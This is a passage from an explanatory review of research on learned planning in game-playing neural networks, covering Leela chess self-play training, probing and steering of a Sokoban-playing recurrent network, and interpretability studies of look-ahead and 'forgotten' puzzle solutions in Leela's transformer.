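Part of the remaining gap could come from imitation itself. Miłosz and colleagues point out that the best move for a player who searches may not be the best for one who doesn't. Suppose a sacrifice wins only if the player finds the next five moves exactly. A searching program will probably find them, so it favours the sacrifice. A network with a 90% chance of finding each move will complete the sequence only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and might do better with a quieter move. Games between searching players also seldom contain the positions that a network reaches after its own mistakes.

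They therefore took one of Leela's strongest networks, which had learned to copy the results of tree search, and let it improve by playing against itself without search. It chose each move in a single pass. After every move, training compared the network's estimates of its chances before and after:

advantage = (1 − v(next position)) − v(current position)

Here v is the expected score of the player to move, so 1 − v(next position) is the expected score of the player who just moved. If a move raises that player's estimated score from 0.60 to 0.70, its advantage is 0.10, and training makes the move more likely.

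A network can learn only from moves it tries, so if it stops trying a move too early, it will never learn that the move was good. Without a safeguard against this, the network ended up giving 99.9% of the probability to a single sequence for the first two moves by each side.

The safeguard was a penalty for neglecting moves that the original network considered promising:

penalty = β × Σ p_old(a) × ln[p_old(a) / p_new(a)]

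The sum covers all legal moves, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original network gave three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Changing them to 80%, 15% and 5% makes the sum 0.10. Changing them to 89.9%, 0.1% and 10% makes it 1.47, because the second move's probability has fallen almost to zero. The network can thus learn to prefer one move strongly while still trying the others.

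Training lasted only 2,000 updates, each using one move from each of 1,024 games. For comparison, the researchers trained a copy of the original network directly on puzzle solutions for the same number of updates.

| Further training | Puzzles solved | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | – |
| Self-play without the penalty | 94.0% | −0.5 |
| Self-play with the penalty | 94.7% | +16.6 |
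| Puzzle solutions | 96.8% | −258 |

Self-play with the penalty also raised success on checkmates in four moves from 77% to 81%. Overall strength rose only slightly. Over 1,000 games against the original network, the improved one won 361, drew 318 and lost 321, a score of 52%. It was also the highest-rated of several versions, each trained only once, so luck may account for part of its lead. A more common type of penalty, which mainly discourages moves to which the original network gave low probability, raised the rating by almost the same amount.

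Training on puzzles made the network much better at solving them but so much worse at playing chess that it lost 730 of 1,000 games to the original network. The researchers attribute this to training on a fixed set of positions instead of those the network reaches in its own games. This is another reason not to use the 2024 network's puzzle score to measure how closely it matched search.

Almost all the improvements came in positions where the original network had nearly chosen the correct move. In 71% of the positions where it chose wrongly, the correct move was its second choice. Self-play with the penalty corrected about 41% of the mistakes where the original network had given the correct move a probability above 30%. It corrected none of the 390 mistakes where that probability was below 5%.

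Miłosz and colleagues show six of the corrected mistakes in detail. In five of them, the original network's value estimate was already 17 to 50 percentage points higher for the winning move than for the move it played. A one-move search would therefore have ranked the winning move higher, as in the left-or-right example, where the values were right even though the policy was wrong.

Copying search therefore doesn't strictly limit a network's strength, since this one improved on its copied policy without any new search. But the gain of 17 points is tiny compared with the hundreds that search added to Leela's policy in the 2024 tournament, and it came from moves that were already plausible under the copied policy. Much longer training might achieve more, since the researchers say that 2,000 updates adjust the network without fundamentally changing it.

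Martin and Sandholm's claim still holds for the best chess play, because no network in these studies has matched the strongest engines without search. But strong play doesn't require search at every move. In the 2024 tournament, Leela's value network looked only one move ahead and came within 52 points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations. Much of these networks' skill still comes from planning, since each of the strongest ones Miłosz and colleagues survey began by imitating a slower, stronger teacher. It remains unknown how strong a chess network could become if its training involved no search.

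## Planning found inside a network trained on Sokoban

In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a network to play Sokoban by trial and error, without a world model or a search procedure. Unlike the chess networks, it had no search program to imitate, yet other researchers later found plans inside it.

In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but can't pull them, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. The levels in these experiments were 10 by 10 squares, including a border of walls, with four boxes and four targets. The agent received a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and received a small penalty for every step.

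### A network that repeats its layers

Guez and colleagues called their design a deep repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An encoder first turns the picture of the level into a grid of numbers. The main part of the network has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers per square in each layer. A *channel* is the set of values that one of those numbers takes across the whole board. Each layer updates the memory at each square from the 3-by-3 patch around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board.

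The standard version has three such layers, and it runs all three in order three times before each move. Researchers call each run a *tick*. If s is the memory, i is the encoded picture and f is one run through the three layers, then

s_new = f(f(f(s_old, i), i), i)

The weights in f are the same at every tick, much as value iteration repeats a single update. The network has nine layers of computation per move, so information can pass from neighbour to neighbour across nine squares. A shortcut sends summaries of each channel to the whole board. The memory carries over to the next move, so a calculation can continue while the agent walks. A final, ordinary network turns the memory into a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward.

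### Three behavioural tests

Guez and colleagues argued that a system that plans should handle new situations, learn from relatively little data and improve when it has more time to compute. To test the first ability, they trained several networks on 900,000 levels for a billion steps, then tested them on new levels.

| Network | Built-in planning structure | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | None | 99% |
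| ResNet, a deep convolutional network | None | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | None | 92% |
| I2A | Rollouts in a learned model | 84% |
| LSTM without a grid-shaped memory | None | 74% |
| ATreeC | A tree of imagined states | 57% |
| VIN | Value iteration | 56% |

All three designs with built-in planning did worse than the general-purpose convolutional ones. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the VIN had far fewer weights and I2A had reached 90% in earlier work with a different training set-up. The DRC's success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes instead of the four it had trained on, compared with 18.5% for a small DRC with one layer and one tick. I2A's success rate had fallen by 34% in a similar test.

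For the second test, the researchers cut the number of training levels to 10,000. The full DRC's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on its training levels, while the small version's was 33.5 points lower. This is surprising, because one might expect a larger network to memorise more and generalise less. With only 1,000 levels, the networks did worse even on the levels they trained on, perhaps because there were too few easy levels to help them progress to harder ones.

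In the third test, the trained agent had to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. These *thinking steps* gave the network more ticks but no new information. They raised the DRC's success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, but did not help an LSTM without a grid.

Explicit search solved more of the hardest levels but took longer. A DRC with nine different layers and one tick solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by the small DRC solved 94% in ten hours.

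### Whether passing the tests makes it a planner

The DRC meets the behavioural standard for planning that Guez and colleagues chose, but the first two tests don't separate planners from reactive policies very well. The ResNet solved 96% of new levels with no memory between moves, and the policy that Groshev and colleagues trained to imitate a planner also transferred to new Sokoban puzzles.

The third test is more informative, because a fixed rule that maps each picture to a move would gain nothing from processing the same picture again. However, the network's memory is blank when a level begins, so the network might benefit only because it needs a few ticks to register where everything is. The test shows that the network continues a useful calculation over several steps, but it doesn't show whether that calculation concerns future moves.

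A network can also fail the third test and still represent a plan. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on a ResNet's activations that predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. Extra thinking steps can't help a ResNet, because it restarts its calculation each time, but its plan improves from layer to layer.

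### Plans that probes can read

Bush and colleagues looked for plans in a DRC they had trained. They guessed that such a network would store its plan square by square, so they trained two probes to make predictions about each square. One predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the other predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both could also predict "never". Each probe used only the 32 numbers stored at that square, and did far better than a probe that used the raw picture. Adding the numbers from neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network was storing this information at the square it concerned.

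When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends during the first few ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network first formed a short route that wouldn't work and then replaced it with a longer one. These examples, which the researchers describe as qualitative, are the paper's main evidence that the network evaluates its plans.

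To test whether the arrows affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers then added the probe's "never" direction to the agent's memory along the short route, and the appropriate arrow at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

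| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions worked surprisingly often, though their success varied greatly between sets. The probe directions still did much better, most clearly in the third layer.

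Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder version of this test on their own DRC, changing the plan about 24,000 times at arbitrary moments in difficult standard levels. Their box probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. Changing the direction the probe read for a box made the agent push the box that way 49% of the time. Many of the failures were pushes that would have made the level unsolvable. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without trapping the box, the success rate rose to 82.5%. The equivalent rate for the agent's own walking directions was only 20.7%. The network therefore seems to plan mainly where the boxes will go and work out the walking from that.

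When the researchers imposed a roundabout route on the network for a few steps and then stopped intervening, it usually formed a better plan and followed it.

Plans appeared early in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network every million steps for the first 50 million training steps, and found that copies with more readable plans also gained more from thinking time. General improvement could raise both measures, so the correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions. In the 2024 network, most of the benefit from thinking time appeared within the first 70 million of about two billion training steps.

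### Pacing to gain time

Extra thinking time helps partly by preventing premature pushes. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at levels that the network solved with six thinking steps but failed without them. In the failed attempts, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early. In one level, it pushed a box to a spot where it later blocked another box. With more time, it moved the boxes in an order that left room for all of them.

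The trained agent also sometimes gives itself extra time to compute by walking in a loop and returning to where it started without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this "pacing". In their version of the game, each step carries a penalty of 0.1 and finishing earns a reward of 10. Ignoring discounting and the smaller rewards, a six-step loop is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than six percentage points.

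The researchers recorded 13,702 loops in medium-difficulty levels, most of which began within the first five steps. Making the agent think for six steps before it moved removed about three-quarters of these early loops. The researchers also stopped the agent just before it began a loop and made it wait for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of cases, it then followed the path it had originally taken after the loop for 30 or more steps. So most loops gave the agent time, and the walking itself hardly mattered.

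The researchers also trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more these agents waited, but the total time they spent moving in loops or waiting stayed about the same.

Plans improved faster during loops. The probe's F1 score, which penalizes both missed moves and false alarms, rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during loops and by 0.60 at comparable moments in other levels. This is weaker evidence, because plans were worse when loops began (51% against 68%) and so had more room to improve. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a loop performed poorly, so the network may have no internal signal for being in one.

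### How the network builds its plans

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the planning procedure from the network's weights. They inspected all 96 channels in its memory and found that single channels stored information that earlier work had needed probes to read. One channel, for example, is highly active at every square from which the agent will later push a box to the right. They called 59 of the channels *path channels* because these channels hold parts of the plan for the boxes or the agent.

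To check these labels, they erased the values the path channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from the current picture. This reduced its success rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps away. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel holds the second push until the first is over and then passes it to the short-term channel.

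The network builds paths with its *kernels*, the 3-by-3 blocks of weights that carry activity between neighbouring squares. In the channel for pushes to the right, one kernel extends a path forwards from a box by spreading activity to the next square on the right. Another extends a path backwards from a target by spreading activity to the left. Weaker kernels carry activity from one direction's channel to another's, so a path can turn, but the network extends paths straight ahead before turning them. Walls produce negative values, and when a path runs into a wall, the same kernels spread these values back along the path.

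### One small level by hand

The map below shows part of a made-up level adapted from an example in the paper. Walls run along its right and bottom edges, and open floor above and to the left lets the agent get behind the box.

| Box | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| C | Wall | Wall |
| D | E | Target |

The box can reach the target by going down through C to D and then right through E. The way through A looks just as good at first, but it ends at B. Leaving out side branches, the network would proceed roughly as follows:

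1. The encoder activates "down" and "right" at the box's square. It also activates "right" at E, because a push to the right from there puts a box on the target.
2. The forward kernels spread "down" from the box's square to C, and "right" from the box's square to A. A backward kernel spreads "right" from E to D.
3. A push down from C would bring a box to D, so a turning kernel uses "right" at D to strengthen "down" at C. The path from the box and the path from the target have now met.
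4. Meanwhile, "right" has spread from A to B, where the next square is a wall. The wall makes "right" negative at B, and a backward kernel carries the negative value to A and then to the box's square.
5. At the box's square, "down" and "right" now compete. Each reinforces itself and suppresses the other until only one remains.

A small lead is enough for the network to settle on one direction. In an invented example, "down" starts at 1.0 and "right" at 0.8, and each update adds half the difference between them to the larger value and subtracts it from the smaller. The values become 1.1 and 0.7, then 1.3 and 0.5, then 1.7 and 0.1. The trained weights have the same pattern. When the researchers deleted the connections between two directions in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

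To move the agent, the network copies the box's path into its agent channels, shifted one square back because the agent pushes from behind. These channels also extend a path from the agent to the square behind the box. Other channels pick out the move at the agent's current square, and the final layers turn that move into an action. As the agent and the boxes move, their new positions cancel the finished parts of the plan.

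In a real 20-by-20 level, the network planned a path back from the target that went straight on at a junction and hit a wall. Negative values spread back to the junction, and the network then found the correct turning. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the values at the wall positive instead, the network planned a path straight through it. They repeated this in 512 other levels, on path segments that the network was about to drop. The change kept the segment in the plan 85% of the time when made in long-term channels and 49% of the time in short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

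The competition between directions appeared within the first 19 million steps, less than 1% of training. Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar channels and kernels, though the competition was clearer in some than in others.

### Which parts of classical search are present

A classical search algorithm has a representation of states, a model of how actions change them, a rule for choosing which options to explore next, and a way to compare the results. The DRC has a version of each. Its path channels record where a box would be and which way it would go next. Its kernels encode that a push moves a box one square, and the negative values rule out pushes into walls. It explores straight lines before turns and compares routes by how strongly their channels are active.

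All four are cruder than in a program such as MuZero. The papers report no representation of a complete future board with every box in its new place. The network extends many path segments at once, which compete locally, rather than listing whole plans and scoring each one.

Short routes usually win because they connect first, not because the network measures their length. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by placing routes of 13 and 7 squares in the network's memory, each with two squares left to complete. The longer route won because its final straight stretch arrived with more activity. When they left three squares of the longer route to complete, the shorter one won.

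Whether this counts as search depends on how much of the classical procedure one requires. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search. They found no sign that it held several plans at once or assigned each plan a value, and the number of thinking steps a level needed was only weakly related to the number of positions a standard search program had to examine. The 2025 work found competing routes and a mechanism that chooses between them, which removes part of that objection, but it doesn't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another. The network meets Bush and colleagues' three-part criterion for planning because it forms routes, drops those that fail and acts on the ones that remain.

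### Larger and stranger levels

The planning part of the network applies the same kernels at every square, so it can run on a board of any size. The final layers accept only 10-by-10 boards, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced them with a small probe that reads the next move from the network's memory. The probe agreed with the original layers on only 78% of moves in medium-difficulty levels, so the results understate what the planning part can do.

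On collections of puzzles made for people, this version solved 221 of 486 levels that fit within 10 by 10 squares, 38 of 203 that were larger in one dimension, and 64 of 484 that were larger in both. Some of the levels it solved had three to four times the area of its training levels. It solved 87% of a set made for children and none of the 50 levels in a collection called "Sokoban".

The network's planning can fail on long paths, even when the route is simple. It solved zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares but failed at 16 by 16, no matter how many thinking steps it had. Activity in the network fades as a path gets longer. If each square kept 80% of the previous square's activity, only 11% would remain after 10 squares and about 0.1% after 30.

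In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2. The network then solved zigzags up to 25 by 25 squares, and a winding level of 40 by 40, without any retraining. In the illustration, each square would now keep 96% of the activity, which leaves 66% after 10 squares. A factor of 1.4 would make activity grow with distance. With that factor, the real network got stuck on a bad path in a 40-by-40 level while activity elsewhere on the board became chaotic. (The paper's main text credits 1.4 with solving a level of that size, but its appendix gives 1.2.)

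Some failures are unrelated to size. In one level, the agent kept trying to put two boxes on the same target. In another, with two equally good paths, it took three steps along one, then went back and took the other. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can change the plan for no apparent reason. Extra thinking steps don't always help, since the network solved one level with up to 16 but failed it with 32 or more.

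Bush and colleagues found that the network still formed sensible plans in levels with extra boxes, with walls that appeared or vanished, and with no agent on the board. The aim in all these tests remained to put boxes on targets. The network's encoder starts paths at targets because training rewarded putting boxes there, so these experiments provide evidence about new layouts but little about new goals.

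Sokoban also suits this design unusually well, because a push changes only neighbouring squares and the network's memory has one place for each square of the board. The LSTM without that layout solved far fewer levels and gained nothing from thinking time. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a ResNet and in a DRC trained on a simplified Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in an environment that matches its structure less closely.

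## Look-ahead found inside the Leela chess network

Unlike the Sokoban network, which learned to plan without a search program to copy, Leela's policy network was trained on the results of tree searches guided by an earlier Leela network, as in AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether such a network picks moves by rules of thumb about the current position or works out some future moves itself. They studied the policy network without Leela's tree search, so it chose each move in a single pass. A Lichess bot that runs a slightly smaller version of the network this way has reached ratings above 2600.

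### One token for each square

The network is a transformer with 15 layers and roughly 100 million weights. It keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the board's 64 squares, just as a language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, or chunk of text. Leela's numbers at first describe the chess piece on the square, and each layer adds the results of its own calculation.

Each layer has 24 *attention heads*, which pass information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much information one square receives from the other. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, and the whole network has about 1.5 million.

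After the last layer, a value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and a separate policy head scores each legal move using only the numbers at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Since the network represents its present move at those two squares, Jenner and colleagues guessed that it might also represent future moves at the squares where they start and end, so they looked there.

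### Choosing the positions

The study started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line of play. Each player's turn counts as one move, so the first move is the network's choice, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the network's follow-up, two turns ahead.

The researchers discarded puzzles if a much smaller network, with 390,000 weights, gave the winning moves more than a very low probability, because rules of thumb might be enough to solve those. They also discarded puzzles that Leela got wrong, because it may still have been looking ahead along some other line, and they wouldn't know which one to look for. Finally, they kept only puzzles in which the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set.

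The selection favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because it captured the piece that had just moved there.

### Following one sacrifice

Chess players name squares by a letter for the column and a number for the row. In one of the selected puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Without the rook move, White would have lost a knight for nothing, so a network that looks ahead should connect g6 with h4.

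To test this with activation patching, the researchers needed a second version of the position that differed in one small detail. They generated many versions automatically, for example by adding or removing a pawn, and chose one that made Leela rate the winning move poorly but hardly affected the small network's output. In this puzzle the change was at h6, in the same column as h4, so it could affect what a rook on h4 attacks. They then patched the numbers at one square, after one layer, from the altered version into the original.

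In the early layers, patching square h6 did the most damage, as expected, because the two inputs differ only there. In the middle layers, h4 became important, although no piece had moved there yet. In the late layers, the important square was g6, where the policy head reads off the knight move.

The same pattern held across the whole set of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured the damage as the drop in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that Leela gives the right move. In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most damaging other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

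Next they looked for how information moved from h4 to g6. They patched one attention head at a time, and patching L12H12 had by far the largest effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, this head's largest attention weight was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first's. Setting this single weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together did much less damage.

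Other heads connect squares that a particular type of piece can move between. The researchers identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They suspected the network uses these heads to work out what a piece could do after a future move. To test this, they took the heads for the piece making the third move and blocked information leaving the square where it would land. In the knight puzzle, this would mean blocking information from h4 in the rook heads, except to d4, where the rook starts. The network could then still consider the rook move but not the check it gives.

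They ran this test only on puzzles whose best line continues past the third move, so that there were further consequences to work out. The block lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect.

Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's landing square. It compares the numbers at each square with those at the first move's landing square:

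score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_first) + c

Here h_y holds the numbers at square y, h_first holds those at the first move's landing square (g6 in the example), and U, V and c are learned in training. The probe's prediction is the square with the highest score. Applied after layer 12, the probe was right for 92% of the puzzles held out from its training. The same kind of probe was right for only 15% on a Leela network with random weights, so the result depends mostly on what Leela has learned. Accuracy as high as 92% was possible only because every selected puzzle has one clearly best line, which Leela finds.

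### Selection and pattern recognition

The selected puzzles are only one in 40 of the original set, so they can show that Leela uses look-ahead, but not how often it relies on it. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they point out that people don't either. Most of the effects were weaker in the 17% of selected puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares. In those puzzles, the special weight in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined, so the evidence from that weight comes mainly from sacrifices.

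A more basic objection is that the squares of future moves might matter because the network recognises patterns, not because it looks ahead. A knight sacrifice followed by a rook checkmate is a familiar theme in chess, and a large network could learn to recognise the arrangement of pieces and answer it with the knight move. The rook's landing square would be part of that arrangement, so patching it would harm the network's play and a probe could find it, even if the network never considered the rook's move. The small network's failures rule out simple patterns, but not ones that only a large network can learn.

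The results for the piece heads are harder to explain this way. They suggest that the network applies general knowledge of how a rook moves to a square the rook has not reached. Even so, Cruz (2025) ran many further tests on the same network in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and could not definitively tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

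The patching results are enough to show learned look-ahead. Planning, in Bush and colleagues' sense, also requires the network to predict a plan's consequences, and the piece heads are less direct evidence that it does. The results don't establish search, which requires comparing several lines, because Jenner and colleagues tested only one line per puzzle.

### Longer lines and competing lines

Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. He labelled the landing squares in order, reusing a number whenever a move returned to an earlier square. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle, because the knight and the pawn that takes it both land on square 1 and the rook lands on square 2. Leela turned out to use different heads for different types:

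| Type | What happens | Heads that mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | L12H12 |
| 111 | The opponent captures, and the player recaptures on the same square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 122 | The opponent moves elsewhere, and the player captures there | None stood out |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | None stood out |

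Within the 112 type, L12H12 also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. Another head, L12H17, mattered more in some longer lines without a checkmate. Leela therefore looks ahead using several mechanisms, each of which works in some kinds of position.

The fifth move's landing square had a strong effect in puzzles of type 11223, where the player makes two sacrifices in a row, and almost none in type 11233, where the player's fifth move captures a piece that has just moved. The third move's landing square likewise had a larger effect in 112 puzzles than in 122 puzzles. Cruz infers that the network reuses similar mechanisms at different distances into the future instead of learning a separate rule for each. Some types, such as 12334, did not fit this account.

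By the seventh move, patching had a small but measurable effect, and the probe did only slightly better than on a network with random weights. Cruz concludes that the network considers up to the seventh move and that this is near its limit. The count includes both players' turns, so the seventh move is the player's fourth.

Probes could find where the opponent's moves would land, but patching those squares had no clear effect unless one of the player's own moves landed there too. It is still unclear why, but Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's replies may be obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the best reply doesn't make the player's first move look any worse.

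To find out whether Leela looks ahead along more than one line, Cruz searched four million puzzles for positions where it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. The player's moves in the two lines also had to land on four different squares, and the solution could not be a checkmate. Only about 600 puzzles qualified.

Patching the third move's landing square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line, as expected if each first move gets support from its own continuation. The effects were modest, and the main results came from small groups of 36 to 111 puzzles. Move probabilities also have to add up to 100%, so anything that lowers the probability of one move raises the combined probability of the rest. The experiment is therefore evidence that both lines are present in the network at once, but not that the network estimates where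 each one leads and compares the results.

Cruz also noticed that L12H12 sometimes connected the squares of the correct line even when Leela played a different move. In positions he composed with two ways to force checkmate, Leela sometimes chose neither.

### Reading the policy layer by layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied such failures systematically in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised November 2026). They adapted the *logit lens*, a technique that shows what a network would answer if it stopped after a given layer. Leela rescales its numbers within every layer, so they could not simply skip the remaining layers. Instead, they set those layers' contributions to zero, kept the rescaling, and passed the result to the policy head, which gave a probability for every legal move.

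These intermediate policies play recognisable chess. In a tournament between them, the rating rose from 351 before the first layer to 993 after six layers. It then rose slowly to 1082 after 11 layers, before climbing to 1670 after 14 and 2268 for the full network. (On Lichess, where it faced only other programs, the full network was rated between 2099 and 2306, depending on the speed of the games.)

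One puzzle that Leela solves is close to a mirror image of the earlier sacrifice. Black moves a knight to g3, a white pawn takes it, and Black moves a rook to h6 for checkmate.

| Layers completed | Probability of the knight move | Most likely other move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5% | Queen to f2, 24.0% |
| 7 | 26.7% | Queen to g1, 22.7% |
| 10 | 19.0% | Queen to g1, 49.0% |
| 13 | 28.0% | Rook to h6, 51.7% |
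| 14 | 49.2% | Pawn to h6, 14.7% |
| 15 | 87.6% | Rook to e8, 1.4% |

The network's top-ranked move changes from layer to layer. After ten layers, it is a queen check that loses the queen. After 13, it is the rook move that would be checkmate if played two turns later but loses if Black plays it immediately. The knight move takes a clear lead only in the last two layers.

### Solutions that disappear from the output

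In other puzzles, the right move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not at the final layer. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solved. They also required the full network to find the player's remaining moves after the right first move had been played. Forgotten puzzles appeared in all the other Leela networks they examined.

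The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela plays a quiet move instead. In 45.6%, the line that Leela misses ends in checkmate.

The researchers repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles and still found signs of look-ahead. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and cutting the special weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. A probe found the third move's landing square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

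In one puzzle with a forced checkmate, look-ahead worked but did not decide the move. Leela gave the winning move a probability of 5.8%, which fell to 1.0% when the researchers cut the special weight in L12H12. Look-ahead therefore raised the odds of the right move about sixfold, but not enough to rank it first. The policy head reads the combined result of everything the network has added at a move's two squares, so other influences can outweigh a correct calculation.

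In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first until the second half of the last layer, where squares no longer exchange information. This fits the idea that something other than look-ahead has the last influence on the choice of move.

It is less certain that look-ahead found the intermediate solutions in the first place. Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the right move ranked first after 14 layers. When they cut the special weight, the right move lost first place in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 weights. Also cutting the corresponding weight in a second head raised the figure to 44.4%. The 29.9% and 44.4% figures are lower bounds, because the information may also travel by other routes, but some of the solutions may have come from rules of thumb.

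In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move Leela chose. This comparison gives the network each new position as a fresh input, which amounts to a one-move search, so it does not show that the network detected the win from the original position. In the original position, the value head gave an average win probability of only 21.6%, compared with 36.3% for a loss. After the right move, the win probability was 75.6%.

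This makes sense because the value head learns to predict the results of games, and a player who usually misses the winning move will usually not win. Its estimate should therefore roughly equal an average over the policy's own moves:

V(position) ≈ Σ p(move) × V(position after the move)

In forgotten puzzles, the right move had an average probability of 16.9% and led to a win probability of 75.7%, so it contributed 12.8 percentage points to the average win probability, weighted by the probability of each move. The other moves contributed 10.2 points, for a total of 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that the value head gave directly. So the network gives a high win probability after the right move is played, but its look-ahead does not carry that information into its evaluation of the position before the move.

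### Steering against safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a preference for safety was overriding the solutions. To measure it, they used formulas from an old version of Stockfish that score features such as the safety of the king. For each layer, they calculated how much the policy's moves would change a feature on average:

preference = Σ p(move) × change in the feature

Suppose a sacrifice lowers a safety score by 40 points and a quiet move raises it by 20. A policy that gives each move a 50% probability has a safety preference of −10, the probability-weighted average of the two changes. A policy that gives the sacrifice 10% and the quiet move 90% has a preference of +14. In Leela's late layers, the preference for protecting its own king and reducing the opponent's threats rose, while the preference for attacking fell.

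The researchers then tried to reverse this shift. Using 10,000 positions from ordinary games, they worked out which change to the network's internal numbers would most increase its preference for reducing the opponent's threats. They then made the opposite change at every square after 14 layers. The solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.5% on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, which they had also used to choose the strength of the change. The change fixed 519 failures and caused 129 new ones. The steered network also solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles outside that set. Random changes helped far less.

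This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but steering did more than uncover hidden solutions, since it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Nearly all solutions to forgotten puzzles begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so anything that makes Leela play more boldly should help. Sandmann and colleagues found that this explains part of the effect, though steering with three of their four safety features worked better than this alone would explain. They do not know exactly how the network implements the preference. Better puzzle results would also not necessarily mean better chess, since the Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues trained on puzzle solutions became much worse at playing whole games.

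### What this says about generality

Look-ahead inside the network did not prevent failures of generalisation on the forgotten puzzles. The training procedure did not favour the wrong moves. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on each puzzle, the right move received 93.1% of the visits on average. They conclude that these positions most likely never occurred in training, and that the network carried over a preference that suits ordinary games to positions where it was wrong.

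Search outside the network usually found the right first move in forgotten puzzles. The table shows how often the full engine did so, depending on how many positions it could examine. In the last column, the researchers took the policy from the network one layer early.

| Positions examined | Normal policy | Policy taken one layer early |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
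| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The way the researchers selected the puzzles explains the zero in the first row, but not the recovery. Search works here because the value head correctly judges the position after the winning move, much as in the left-or-right example. The last layer also helps on some puzzles. Without search, taking the policy one layer early would lose 23.3% of the puzzles that Leela normally solves.

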